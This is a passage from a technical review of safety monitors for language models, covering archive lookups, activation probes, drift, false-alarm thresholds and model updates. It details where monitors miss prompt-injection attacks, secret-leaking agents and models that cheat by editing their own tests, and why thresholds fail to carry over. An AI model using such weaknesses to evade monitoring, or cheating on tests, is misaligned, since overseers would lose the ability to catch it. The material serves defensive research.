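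They also tried adding 1,000 random payments a day to the training data and labelling them all genuine without checking. This raised precision by 5.84%. With fraud at 0.2%, only about two of the 1,000 labels would be wrong. An operator could collect benign examples for an archive in the same way. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a daily sample of 1,000 would contain a harmful one about once every 100 days. But this only improves the archive's coverage of ordinary traffic, and someone would still have to check requests to find missed attacks.

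Auditing more payments can reduce the total number that people have to review. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) simulated a system that approves payments automatically only while random audits show that few approved payments are fraudulent. On one set of online payments, auditing 5% of them left people reviewing 27.0% of all payments. Auditing 10% reduced this to 23.2%, because the extra evidence allowed more automatic approvals. Auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%, because the audits themselves added so many reviews.

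Audit results also go out of date. Deng proves that past labels alone can't limit today's risk, because the same history is compatible with every unchecked payment today being fraudulent and with none being so. The operator has to assume a maximum rate of change, $L$, and add an allowance for the average age of the evidence:

$$\text{current risk} \le U + L \times \text{average age}$$

where $U$ is the upper limit that the audits support. In one example, 6,643 audits with an average age of 15.2 days had found 85 frauds, giving a $U$ of 1.906% against a permitted risk of 2%. This leaves room for the risk to rise by only about 0.006 percentage points a day.

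Random audits find far fewer misses when harm is very rare. In the earlier example, a service gets 10 million requests a day and the monitor misses 10 of the 100 harmful ones. Auditing 1,000 random unflagged requests a day would find a missed harmful request about once every three years. If half of the misses were among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged requests, auditing 1,000 of those a day would find one every two days on average. Most audits should therefore go to requests that are likely to be misses, such as those just below the threshold or those that a text classifier flags but the monitor doesn't. A few should stay random, because a new kind of attack may get a low score from both.

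### What can change

Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, distinguish changes in the inputs $x$, in how common each label $y$ is, and in the label that belongs to a given input. Strictly, only the last is concept drift, but security researchers often use the term for all three. Any of these changes can be sudden, gradual or recurring.

| Change | Card fraud | Language model |
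|---|---|---|
| Mix of traffic, $P(x)$ | Customers move their grocery shopping online | A new customer sends long legal contracts |
| Share that is harmful, $P(y)$ | Thieves buy a batch of stolen card numbers | A jailbreak spreads on social media and more users try it |
| Meaning of the same signal, $P(y \mid x)$ | Thieves test stolen cards with small donations that look like anyone's | Drug dealers adopt an ordinary product name as a code word |
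| Sudden change | A popular shop closes and its customers switch overnight | The operator launches file uploads and prompts become ten times longer |
| Recurring change | Spending rises every December | Students ask for more essay help every exam season |

A change in the meaning of requests is the hardest for an archive to handle, because new harmful requests look like stored benign ones. Measuring their distance from the stored cases can't reveal the problem, so the operator needs new labels. A change in the mix of requests is easier to notice but can cause many false alarms. Replacing the monitored model also changes the activations, even if the traffic stays the same.

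Sudden drift can do damage before anyone responds, even though *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) describes it as the easiest kind to detect. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues created a sudden change by joining payments from non-consecutive months. The share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 12.5% for a classifier that used only late labels, and by 7.7% for one that also used investigators' findings.

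### Asking how unlike the stored cases a new one is

*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes that correct labels often arrive late in malware detection too, so researchers can't simply monitor a detector's accuracy. *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) instead looks for new programs that fit badly with the stored examples of their predicted class. Barbero and colleagues later made the method faster and tested it more realistically.

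The method first gives every item a score $\alpha$ for how unlike the stored cases of its predicted class it is. Like Papernot and McDaniel's image method, it then works out what share of the calibration cases score at least as high, here using $n$ cases from the predicted class:

$$p = \frac{\#\{i : \alpha_i \ge \alpha_{\text{new}}\}}{n}$$

If $p$ is 0.02 and the threshold is 0.05, the detector withholds its verdict and sends the item for further checks.

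The choice of $\alpha$ matters a great deal for an archive. One version of $\alpha$ for nearest-neighbour lookups is the share of neighbours with a different label. Like any unweighted vote, this share ignores how far away the neighbours are, so an archive should use distance instead, or as well.

Barbero and colleagues trained a classifier on Android apps from 2014 and tested it month by month on apps from the next four years. In under a year, it was doing worse than guessing when it had to judge every app. Letting it withhold verdicts kept its F1 score above 0.8 for two years on the apps it did judge. Using the classifier's own probabilities to decide when to withhold a verdict worked much less well.

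In two versions of the method, F1 on the withheld apps was zero, which means the classifier missed every malicious app among them. F1 doesn't count harmless apps that the classifier labelled correctly, so a score of zero doesn't show that withholding each of these apps was useful.

The 2017 test made drift too easy to detect. It combined two separate app collections, so the new apps differed from the old ones more than they would have through ordinary change. Barbero and colleagues used a single collection, in which the apps changed more gradually.

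The method withheld about 26 verdicts a day, fewer than the 80 apps a day that an average company can label, by one estimate. It could withhold up to 15% during calibration. On a service with 10 million requests a day, 15% would be 1.5 million, so a second classifier would have to handle the withheld requests, with people checking only a sample.

Using automatic labels to save that work is risky. Barbero and colleagues also tested DroidEvolver, which compares new apps with a small buffer of past ones and updates itself using its own predictions as labels. It was stable for most of a two-year test, but its performance fell in the last four months because wrong labels led to more wrong labels. They suspect that the buffer was too small to represent the range of apps.

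More recently, *AsmRAG* (2026) reported an encouraging result for lookups. Its malware detector retrieves stored code with a similar function. On programs up to about 18 months newer than the stored ones, the detector's F1 fell from 0.968 to 0.951, while the F1 of EMBER, a classifier based on file features, fell from 0.948 to 0.905. The two methods also use different information about each program, so the advantage may come from how AsmRAG represents code rather than from the archive.

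### Why tests have to run forward in time

*Tesseract* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) re-examined three Android malware classifiers on 129,000 apps spanning over three years and confirmed that earlier published results were biased. Papers had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99. *Tesseract* attributes the bias to unrealistic proportions of malware and to training and test sets that mixed older and newer apps.

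A random split causes the second problem. Suppose a jailbreak appears in June and has 100 variants by August. If a researcher puts a random 80% of all cases in the archive, about 80 of those variants will be there when the monitor is tested on the rest. A real archive would have had none on the day the jailbreak appeared. The random test therefore measures how well the monitor recognises an attack that the operator has already seen many times.

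*AndroTruth* (2025) found that this problem persists. Two systems for identifying malware families did much worse when trained on earlier samples and tested on later ones than when tested on a random split, even though the families were the same. Many benchmarks can't support such a test. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that data from a single moment can't show drift, however a researcher divides them.

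### Rules for a dated archive

Every entry should record the date of the request and the date the operator learned its label. Choosing the right date can take care. For Android apps, *Self-Supervised Learning for Android Malware Detection on a Time-Stamped Dataset* (2026) warns that the date in an app's main file may not match its release date. An entry should also record whether its label came from an alarm, an audit, a user's report or an assumption, and how likely the operator was to select that case. The operator can then remove assumed labels if they prove wrong, and use the selection probabilities to estimate the overall miss rate from audits that favoured suspicious requests.

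Benign entries should expire sooner than harmful ones, because ordinary traffic is plentiful and easy to replace, while confirmed attacks are scarce and old attacks can return. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe earlier fraud-detection methods that similarly keep old fraud cases. Harmful entries still need review when the operator's policy changes or a word takes on a new meaning.

A longer expiry period keeps more cases but makes them older. With labels that arrive after $d$ days and a window of $W$ days, Deng gives the average age as

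$$d + \frac{W - 1}{2}$$

If labels arrive after seven days, the cases in an eight-day window are 10.5 days old on average, and those in a 30-day window are 21.5 days old. To prepare for changes that recur, the operator could, for example, save the benign cases from last year's exam season and bring them back when the next one starts.

Recently reviewed cases should have their own lookup, separate from the older and larger archive, so that old benign cases don't outweigh a few new attacks. The monitor should then average the two scores. The fraud study supports this separation for trained classifiers, but an operator would need to test whether it also helps a lookup.

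The operator should test the monitor by replaying past traffic. The operator restores the archive as it stood on a given date, with only the labels known by then, and sets the threshold using data from the few weeks before it. The monitor then scores the following month's traffic at its natural base rate. The operator repeats the test for several months because a single month may contain no important change.

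## Agent monitors tested as alarm systems

A monitor that ranks past cases well may still have no usable threshold for raising alarms, especially with agents, which give the monitor many chances to raise a false one. In October 2026, Gao audited activation monitors in four settings to find out whether their scores could be used to raise alarms while keeping false alarms under a fixed limit.

All of Gao's activation monitors are trained probes, so their detection rates don't apply to monitors that use archives. The conclusions about thresholds still apply, because the method for setting thresholds uses only the monitor's scores. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, proved the underlying result for any scoring method, and *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a similar guarantee as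 largely independent of the scoring model.

A limit on false alarms doesn't guarantee any level of detection. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, calibrated a single threshold on two datasets of harmful content, and false alarms stayed within the limit on both. Detection was close to 100% with a text classifier trained for the task but below 80% with a general-purpose one.

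### Many readings, one alarm

Reviewers usually investigate a whole task rather than a single reading, so Gao counts false alarms per task. Suppose a benign task gives the monitor $n$ independent readings, each with a false-alarm rate of $p$. The chance of at least one false alarm is

$$R = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p$ at 5%, this is 23% for five readings, 40% for ten and 64% for 20.

Readings from one task are rarely independent. If they always cross the threshold together, ten readings are no worse than one and $R$ stays at 5%. If no two ever cross it on the same task, the chances add up to 50%. In general,

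$$p \le R \le \min(1, np)$$

An operator who knows only the rate per reading therefore can't work out how many tasks will raise an alarm.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested a probe on agents that held a secret while another agent pressed them to reveal it. The probe read the agent's activations before each model call, and its threshold was set to flag 5% of harmless calls. Episodes in which the agent never gave in had a median of 23 scored calls, so the probe would have flagged about 69% of them if its false alarms had been independent. It flagged 59%, because the false alarms clustered in the same episodes.

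Running several detectors on one task also increases false alarms. In *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, seven detectors each set to a 10% false-alarm rate produced a combined review rate of 47%, compared with the 52% expected from independent detectors. An operator with separate archives for phishing, malware and fraud would have the same problem if each archive could raise its own alarm.

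Scoring each task by its highest reading and setting the threshold on those scores controls the false alarm rate per task, but it makes the threshold much stricter. With ten independent readings, a 5% false alarm rate per task allows only about 0.5% per reading. Raghav's probe caught 82% of the calls that leaked the secret when the threshold was set per call. When the threshold was set to flag about 5% of the episodes without a leak, the probe caught only 26% of the leaking episodes.

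In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that reads an agent's text log and predicts whether its run will fail. They used the highest score from each successful run to set an alarm threshold, aiming to flag 10% of such runs. In tests on four benchmarks, the monitor flagged 7% to 13% of successful runs and caught 56% to 93% of failing runs before they ended, depending on the benchmark.

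### Why a 5% threshold needs 59 benign tasks

A 5% threshold can be set at the score that 5% of the calibration tasks exceed. Tong and colleagues simulated this method with 1,000 datasets, and only about half of the thresholds had a true error rate below 5%. The others were too lenient because the calibration data differed by chance from the wider population.

Gao's certified thresholds require 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is no more than 5%. The strictest threshold the calibration data can supply is the highest benign score. It is too lenient only if every calibration task scores below the level that exactly 5% of all benign tasks exceed. Each task has a 95% chance of doing so, and for $m$ independent tasks the chance is $0.95^m$. With 58 tasks this is 5.1%, and with 59 it is 4.8%. For any budget $\alpha$ and permitted chance of error $\delta$, the minimum is

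$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1 - \alpha)}$$

At 95% confidence, a 10% budget needs 29 benign tasks and a 1% budget needs 299.

With the minimum number of benign tasks, a single odd one can set the threshold. More data let the operator ignore a few of the highest scores. With 372 benign tasks, Gao could use the 12th-highest score for the 5% budget, a lower threshold that catches more.

The calculation works only if the tasks are independent. Suppose an operator has 60 readings, ten from each of six tasks, and the readings within a task are almost identical. The chance that all six tasks score below the critical level is $0.95^6$, or 74%, so the highest score would usually be too low to use as the alarm threshold. More readings from those six tasks would barely change this. Li, Fan and Zhuang apply the same principle to error margins in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026). Their test contained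 about 200 clean steps but only 20 agent runs, so they estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole runs.

### Certifying an archive's threshold

*From Actions to Understanding* (2026) describes how the operator has to split the benign cases between the archive and calibration. A stored case is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, so it looks more familiar than a new benign case would. A probe's threshold also has to be set on cases that weren't used to train it. When Raghav set the per-episode threshold using the training episodes, the probe flagged 29% of new episodes without a leak instead of 5%.

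An unweighted vote among five neighbours at one layer has only six possible scores, from 0 to 1.0. Gao's rule raises an alarm only when a score is above the threshold. If the threshold is the highest score among the benign calibration cases, a single benign case with five harmful neighbours sets it to 1.0, and the monitor can never raise an alarm. Averaging votes over many layers, as SALLIE does, makes this less likely.

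The certificate also applies to a fixed scoring rule. Each addition to an archive changes the scores, so the operator has to rescore the calibration cases and reset the threshold. This takes little computation, but the calibration cases must not influence edits to the archive. If the operator deletes an entry because it caused false alarms on those cases, the new threshold will look safer than it is.

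### The four settings

Gao compared a text monitor, an activation probe and a combination of the two in each setting. The text monitor also used forecasts from a separate 14-billion-parameter language model, except on high-stakes messages.

Two settings involve single requests. The first uses high-stakes messages from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025). These messages suggest that the interaction could lead to significant harm, as medical questions can. The second is a refusal test, in which the monitor predicts, before Llama-3.2-3B starts to answer a request, whether the model will refuse.

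The other two involve agents built on Qwen2.5-7B. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents use tools and encounter injected instructions. The monitor reads the agent's activations just after the agent receives the injected text and predicts whether it will carry out the attacker's goal. Gao treats the ten attempts at each case as one alarm unit, as if a product retried the task. ST-WebAgentBench tests browser agents, here on customer-records software. The monitor predicts task failure before each browser action, and the alarm unit is a task template, which can produce several similar runs.

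In this table, "benign" means that the predicted event did not happen. Each result gives the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate in the test.

| Setting and monitor | Benign units for calibration | AUROC | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages, combined | 69 | 0.957 | 64.2% / 0.7% | 74.2% / 2.3% |
| Refusals, combined | 372 | 0.935 | 71.9% / 2.4% | 78.2% / 9.1% |
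| AgentDojo, combined | 100 | 0.799 | 2.6% / 0% | 57.9% / 20.0% |
| AgentDojo, last-token probe | 100 | 0.803 | 5.3% / 0% | 52.6% / 18.7% |
| AgentDojo, probe averaged over tokens | 100 | 0.922 per run | 0% / 0% | 10.5% / 0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, last-token probe | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

No monitor met Gao's own requirement, set beforehand, of detecting at least 80% of positive cases at both budgets. A lower rate could still be worthwhile for a first filter that takes little compute.

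### Too few calibration cases

ST-WebAgentBench supplied only 23 benign templates for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% budget, even though the test alone contained 2,237 readings. Gao's rule sets no threshold in this situation, so the monitor never raises an alarm. It therefore has no false alarms, but Gao rightly doesn't count this as a success.

An operator could accept a weaker guarantee, such as the one Huang and colleagues use, which keeps the false-alarm rate within a set limit on average over possible calibration sets. For a 5% limit, it needs only 19 benign cases. But an operator has only one calibration set. If the alarm threshold were the highest score among 23 benign cases, the true false-alarm rate would exceed 5% almost a third of the time.

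Another way to avoid the minimum number of cases is to assume a shape for the data. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) assumes bell curves for a medical dataset with only 31 cases of mesothelioma, too few to certify a 5% limit on missed cases without such an assumption. Assuming bell curves would be risky for an activation monitor, given how far LatentBiopsy's bell curve underestimated false alarms.

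A shortage of calibration cases probably also lowered detection on high-stakes messages. With only 69 benign messages for calibration, Gao had to use the highest benign score as the threshold for a 5% false-alarm limit. The monitor then flagged only 0.7% of benign test messages, so its 64% detection rate was measured at a much stricter threshold than the limit required. More calibration data might have allowed a looser threshold.

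### Scores that overlap

More calibration data would not have helped much with refusals at the 5% budget. A threshold aimed at the full 5%, with no safety margin for certification, would have raised the probe's detection rate only from 71.9% to 74.8%. The remaining refusals scored no higher than some requests that the model answered.

The overlap was far worse on AgentDojo. The 5% threshold was the second-highest score among 100 benign cases, so two unusual benign cases were enough to raise it above the scores of nearly all the unsafe ones. The last-token probe and the text monitor each detected two of the 38 unsafe cases. The probe that averaged over tokens detected none, despite its AUROC of 0.922. Part of that gap arises because the AUROC compares individual runs, while the detection rate counts whole cases. With only 38 cases, detecting none is also compatible with a true detection rate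 of up to 9%.

In 31 of those 38 cases, the agent carried out the injected instruction in some attempts but not in others. The monitor takes its reading before the agent acts, when the attempts may still look almost the same. If so, a threshold low enough to catch the unsafe attempts would flag many of the safe ones too.

The number of attempts also affects the results. At the 5% budget, the text monitor detected 36% of unsafe cases with one attempt per case but 5% with ten. Gao repeated the test using each of the ten attempts alone, and at the 10% budget the combined monitor's detection rate ranged from 0% to 96%. These figures are unstable because there were few unsafe cases. Still, an operator whose product never retries a task would need a separate test, since the results for ten attempts don't apply to one.

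Choosing a monitor by its AUROC can make detection worse, as it can in card fraud detection. Gao retrained the refusal probe to rank requests well only at false-alarm rates from 0% to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% false-alarm limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. This is weak evidence for the training method, because Gao had already seen the test results and a version trained for the 5% limit reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

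A high AUROC can also come from the wrong signal. Li and colleagues tested a probe that detected screenshots containing a malicious banner with an AUROC of 0.998. When they replaced the banner's text with gibberish but kept its position, colour and font, the probe couldn't reliably tell the gibberish banner from the malicious one.

### Thresholds that do not carry over

AgentDojo had enough benign cases to certify a 10% threshold, with a calculated upper limit of 8.9% on the last-token probe's false-alarm rate. In the test, the probe raised false alarms on 14 of 75 benign cases, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, a rate this high would occur in fewer than 1 in 500 tests. The text monitor and the combined monitor both had false-alarm rates of 20.0%, so the problem isn't specific to activations. Gao used different user tasks for calibration and testing,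 as would happen when customers bring an operator new kinds of work.

False alarms on AgentDojo were also concentrated in tasks involving Slack, a workplace messaging service. At the 5% budget, the text monitor flagged 14.3% of benign Slack cases, compared with 2.7% of benign cases overall. Certifying a separate 5% threshold for each kind of task would take at least 59 benign cases of each kind.

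Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, found the same problem in DonkeyRail, a monitor that works much more like an archive lookup. It compares the wording of an agent's reply with ten retrieved records and flags close matches, which may be copies of an injected instruction. Xiao set a threshold for each of two models, using 192 legitimate replies from each, and the thresholds flagged none of those replies. On 192 replies to new request templates, they flagged 7.8% for one model and 35.9% for the other. Many of these replies quoted or reused a record because the user had asked for it. For the first model, the monitor caught only one of the 19 replies that passed a working instruction on to later agents.

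The 192 calibration replies came from only 24 request templates. Replies to the same template are probably similar, so Xiao had far fewer than 192 independent cases. An operator who calibrated an archive on a handful of large customers would have the same problem and might not discover it until a new customer arrived.

### Where activations helped

At the 5% budget, adding activations to text produced gains on high-stakes messages and refusals that are unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% intervals are 15 to 43 percentage points for high-stakes messages and 8 to 14 points for refusals, and false alarms stayed within the budget. Of the 969 refusal requests in the test, 207 had also appeared in the training data. Leaving those out reduced the gain on refusals from 11 points to 8, which is still a clear improvement. At the 10% budget, the gain on high-stakes messages was too uncertain to rule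 out zero. Activations brought no clear improvement over text in either agent setting.

McKenzie and colleagues also found that probes did poorly at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-alarm rate, their best probe detected 43% of high-stakes messages, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. They recommend using probes as a first filter for a more expensive model, a role in which a higher false-alarm rate is acceptable.

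Gao's audit is too narrow to show that activation monitors generally fail on agents. Both agent tests used one small model, one layer and a few kinds of task, and the AgentDojo test included only one attack. The AgentDojo test also had only 38 unsafe cases, two fewer than Gao's minimum. This shortfall hardly affects the result at the 5% budget, because detecting two more cases would have raised the last-token probe's total only to four of 40. The two settings with better results are weak for a different reason, because Gao had seen earlier results on the same benchmarks before designing the analysis.

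### What an alarm costs

Gao didn't measure the effort of reviewing an alarm or the harm from blocking an agent, so the audit can't show whether any of these monitors would be worth using. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured how intervening after an alarm affects an agent's success rate. They trained a small language model to predict from an agent's text log whether its task would fail. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The predictor's AUROC was 0.94, but on one set of questions these interventions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate by about 26 percentage points and GLM-4.7's by no more than 4.

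Let $p$ be the share of tasks that would fail without intervention, $r$ the share of those that intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of otherwise successful tasks that it spoils. The success rate changes by

$$\Delta = p\,r - (1 - p)\,d$$

In a pilot on simulated household tasks, $p$ was 89%, $r$ was 12% and $d$ was 56%, so the predicted gain was about 4.5 percentage points. With the same $r$ and $d$, intervention would do more harm than good if fewer than 82% of tasks were going to fail.

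An operator watching for harmful behavior could use the same formula, with $p$ as the share of tasks that are harmful and $r$ as the share of those that the response stops. Harm is much rarer than failure, so even with a small $d$, the response spoils many tasks for each harmful one it stops, although stopping one serious harm may justify that. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 tasks before deployment. A pilot that size could show that a response often spoils benign tasks, but it would probably include no harmful tasks for measuring $r$.

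## What happens to an archive when the model is updated

A certified threshold is valid only while the model stays the same. Operators change their models to make them cheaper to run, to adapt them to a customer's work or to move to the developer's next release. Each change alters some of the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and so alters the activations it computes from a given text. The archive still holds vectors from the old weights, but live requests now produce vectors from the new ones.

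### The same prompt lands elsewhere

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured this shift on four base models and successors trained from them. Some successors were distilled, which here means fine-tuning the base model on reasoning written by a stronger model. The base and distilled models' vectors for the same prompt had a cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.96. Across the distilled and chat successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17° to 35°.

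Probes trained on the base models still worked on the successors, where their AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. A probe measures only how far a vector lies along one direction, so movement at right angles to that direction doesn't change its score. A nearest-neighbour lookup compares whole vectors, so the same movement can change its results.

Suppose the first of two coordinates tracks harm and the second is unrelated to it. The archive holds a harmful case at (1, 0), a benign case at (−1, 0) and an unusual benign case at (−1, 2). An update then adds 3 to the second coordinate of every new vector, so a harmful request moves from (1, 0) to (1, 3). Its cosine similarity is now 0.32 to the stored harmful case and 0.71 to the unusual benign case. Because its nearest neighbour is benign, the request gets through, although a probe that used only the first coordinate would still catch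 it. If the archive held only the benign case at (−1, 0), a repeat of that benign request would now land at (−1, 3). Its similarity to the stored case would be 0.32 instead of 1, and a benign-only monitor would probably flag it.

How much the vectors shift depends on the kind of update. Tsatsos found that reinforcement learning alone barely moved them, with similarities of at least 0.9998. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probe directions across training stages of the Olmo models. The directions from the three stages after the base model were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, but their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one. An archive is therefore more likely to remain usable after a late training step than after the move from a base model to a chat model.

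High similarity between two models' activations doesn't prove that a monitor still works. Shire and Kim compared Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B using a standard similarity index and measured at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer they checked, but a frozen probe's false-alarm rate still roughly tripled.

### Which updates break a frozen probe

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports the broadest test so far. Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then froze the probes and applied twelve kinds of update to the models. With six layers and five training runs per probe, this gave 2,520 completed comparisons of a probe's AUROC before and after an update.

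Five of the updates quantised the model, which means storing its numbers less precisely to save memory. The others fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, or with QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model. Duan counted a drop in AUROC of at least 0.05 as large.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
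| Quantisation, all forms | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The range in the first row covers the medians for three groups of quantisation methods. Merging the LoRA weights into the model made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change in weights rather than from how the operator serves them.

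Large drops occurred in 57% of cells for personal data, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. These figures include quantisation, which accounts for a third of the cells but almost none of the drops. The totals imply that, among the cells for fine-tuning alone, at least 82% of those for personal data had a large drop. Duan points out that some of the fine-tuning directly retrained how the model handles personal data.

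The low figure for refusal may not carry over to other fine-tuning. Duan's refusal probes had to distinguish XSTest's alarming but harmless prompts from their unsafe counterparts. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained probes on XSTest and then fine-tuned two Qwen models to refuse harmful requests. After the fine-tuning, ordinary probes lost 5 to 10 points of AUROC on average.

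The losses were larger at a strict threshold. The high-stakes probes' AUROC fell by a median of 0.014, but at a 1% false-alarm rate, their detection rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

Duan's results look much worse than Tsatsos's, which may be partly because their methods differed. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of each prompt and chose a layer that performed well, while Duan used only the last token and reported on six layers from shallow to deep. Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens and found a median loss of about 0.009 in their LoRA tests, but they could not explain why this differed from Duan's figure. Duan's set-up is the closest to those of kNNGuard and SALLIE, which also use the last token.

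### Moved, not erased

Fine-tuning moved the information that the probes relied on but didn't destroy it. Duan trained new probes on the updated model in 42 cells, and they recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. Retraining wouldn't have helped if the information were gone.

Duan could therefore repair the old probes without any new labels. Running a set of unlabelled prompts through both models gives pairs of vectors, $h_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $h_{\text{new}}(x)$. From these, Duan fitted a matrix $A$ for which

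$$A\,h_{\text{new}}(x) \approx h_{\text{old}}(x)$$

and gave the old probe $A\,h_{\text{new}}(x)$ in place of the new vector. Of 216 cells in this experiment, 111 needed repair, and the method repaired all of them. The standard was lenient, since winning back half of the lost AUROC was enough, but the typical result was much better. For personal data, AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. When Duan shuffled the pairs, the repaired probes did much worse, so the map had to match each prompt with itself.

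*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found the same pattern in smaller models that were still in training. Probe performance fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, and a map fitted without labels restored it in all nine cases. A map that could only rotate the vectors recovered about half of the lost performance, so an update also stretches or skews the activation space.

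Restoring AUROC doesn't restore the false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim realigned probes in 27 tests and kept the old threshold. With one kind of map, the false-alarm rate was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests. With a map limited to rotation, it was that far off in 13 of them.

All of these experiments used frozen probes. None of these studies moved an archive of labelled cases from one model to another, so the advice below on archives is an inference from the probe results and from text search.

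### Running the stored prompts again

The safest option is to run every stored prompt through the new model:

1. Recreate each input exactly as the new model would receive it in use, with its current system instructions, chat template and any images or tool outputs.
2. Save the new vectors from the chosen layers and token positions, and delete the old ones.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on the vectors, such as kNNGuard's averages and layer weights.
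4. Reset the threshold on benign prompts kept outside the archive, then check detection on harmful prompts that are also outside it.

To rebuild the archive for the updated model, the operator needs the text of every case, labels that still apply and some computing time. At the speed Azov and colleagues measured on Gemma-3, SALLIE's roughly 64,000 cases would take about three hours if each were 1,000 tokens long. kNNGuard's 100 prompts take less than ten seconds.

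Shire and Kim found that resetting the threshold brought false alarms back to target in all nine cells where they reported it. Resetting it requires running the calibration prompts through the new model, because scores from before the update no longer apply. Checking the detection rate is just as important as checking false alarms. After an update from one version of Mistral-7B-Instruct to the next, a frozen probe's false alarms fell to a small fraction of the target, but its detection rate also fell, from 74% to 37%.

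If an archive records what a model wrote, the operator can feed that text to the new model as input. This works because reading a token gives the same activation as writing it, as Mallagundla and Patel noted.

### Realigning the old vectors

If the text is gone, the operator can fit a map like Duan's. The operator can then use it to convert each live vector to the old space, which adds a matrix multiplication to every request, or to convert the stored vectors to the new space once. Fitting the map requires access to both models and a set of prompts to run through them. The prompts need no labels and can be public, so none has to come from the archive.

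Text search gives a reason for caution, because search systems store a vector for each document and face the same question when the program that produces the vectors is replaced. In Vejendla (2025), *Drift-Adapter*, an adapter that mapped new queries into the old space preserved 95% to 99% of the recall that re-encoding every document would have achieved. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When the Bill Falls* that an adapter should instead be compared with the old system, since one that does worse is worse than no upgrade. In one of their examples, a full upgrade would have raised the share of relevant documents in the top ten from 83% to 88%, while the best of five kinds of adapter would have lowered it to about 56%. Only adapters between two models of the same family beat the old system, and by a negligible margin.

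These adapters may have failed where Duan's succeeded because search must find the right neighbours, whereas a probe needs only one direction to be right. An archive is less strict than search but stricter than a probe, since a wrong neighbour does no harm if it has the right label. Most of the search upgrades also switched between quite different models, while Duan fine-tuned a single one. Realignment is therefore more promising after light fine-tuning than after a change of model family, and the operator should test it on known cases first.

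Zhao and colleagues also tested ways to re-encode documents gradually, as they are needed for queries. If the operator wants to retire the old index, these methods only postpone the work, because every document must eventually be re-encoded. Postponing it can be worthwhile for 8.8 million passages, but gains little for an archive that takes three hours to re-encode.

### Rebuilding, or keeping the old model as a monitor

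Rebuilding an archive means collecting and labelling new cases from the new model's traffic. It doesn't require the old text, but it takes reviewers' time, and confirmed cases of a rare harm may take months to accumulate. The operator may have to rebuild the archive if the old text is gone and realignment fails, or if the old labels no longer apply.

A fourth option is to keep the old model running to supply activations for the monitor. kNNGuard already works this way, since it processes each prompt with a separate small model. The operator can then replace the main assistant without changing the archive. This requires an extra model run per request, and the monitor loses information specific to the new model, such as whether that model is about to refuse or is starting to cheat on a task. The option therefore suits archives of harmful requests better than archives of model misconduct.

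### Labels that expire with the model

Some labels in an archive describe the request, while others describe what the old model did. A request for a phishing email aimed at bank customers is harmful whichever model receives it, so its label remains correct after an update unless the operator's policy changes. A label such as "This prompt leads the model to fake its test results" may be false for the new model, even if the two models' activations are perfectly aligned.

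After an update, some labels on recorded text remain valid and others need to be checked. If an old model wrote code that edits its own tests, the code is still an example of cheating, so the vectors from those tokens can keep their label. But the operator needs to run the new model on the prompt several times to see whether it still cheats before keeping the label "about to cheat" on the vector from the end of the prompt.

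The type of training affects how many labels need checking. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Supervised fine-tuning changed behaviour more, especially on safety, factuality and controllability. Reinforcement learning moved the alignment measures by an average of only 1.53 percentage points. Behaviour can still reverse on the few prompts in an archive when the average change is small, so behavioural labels need checking after either kind of training.

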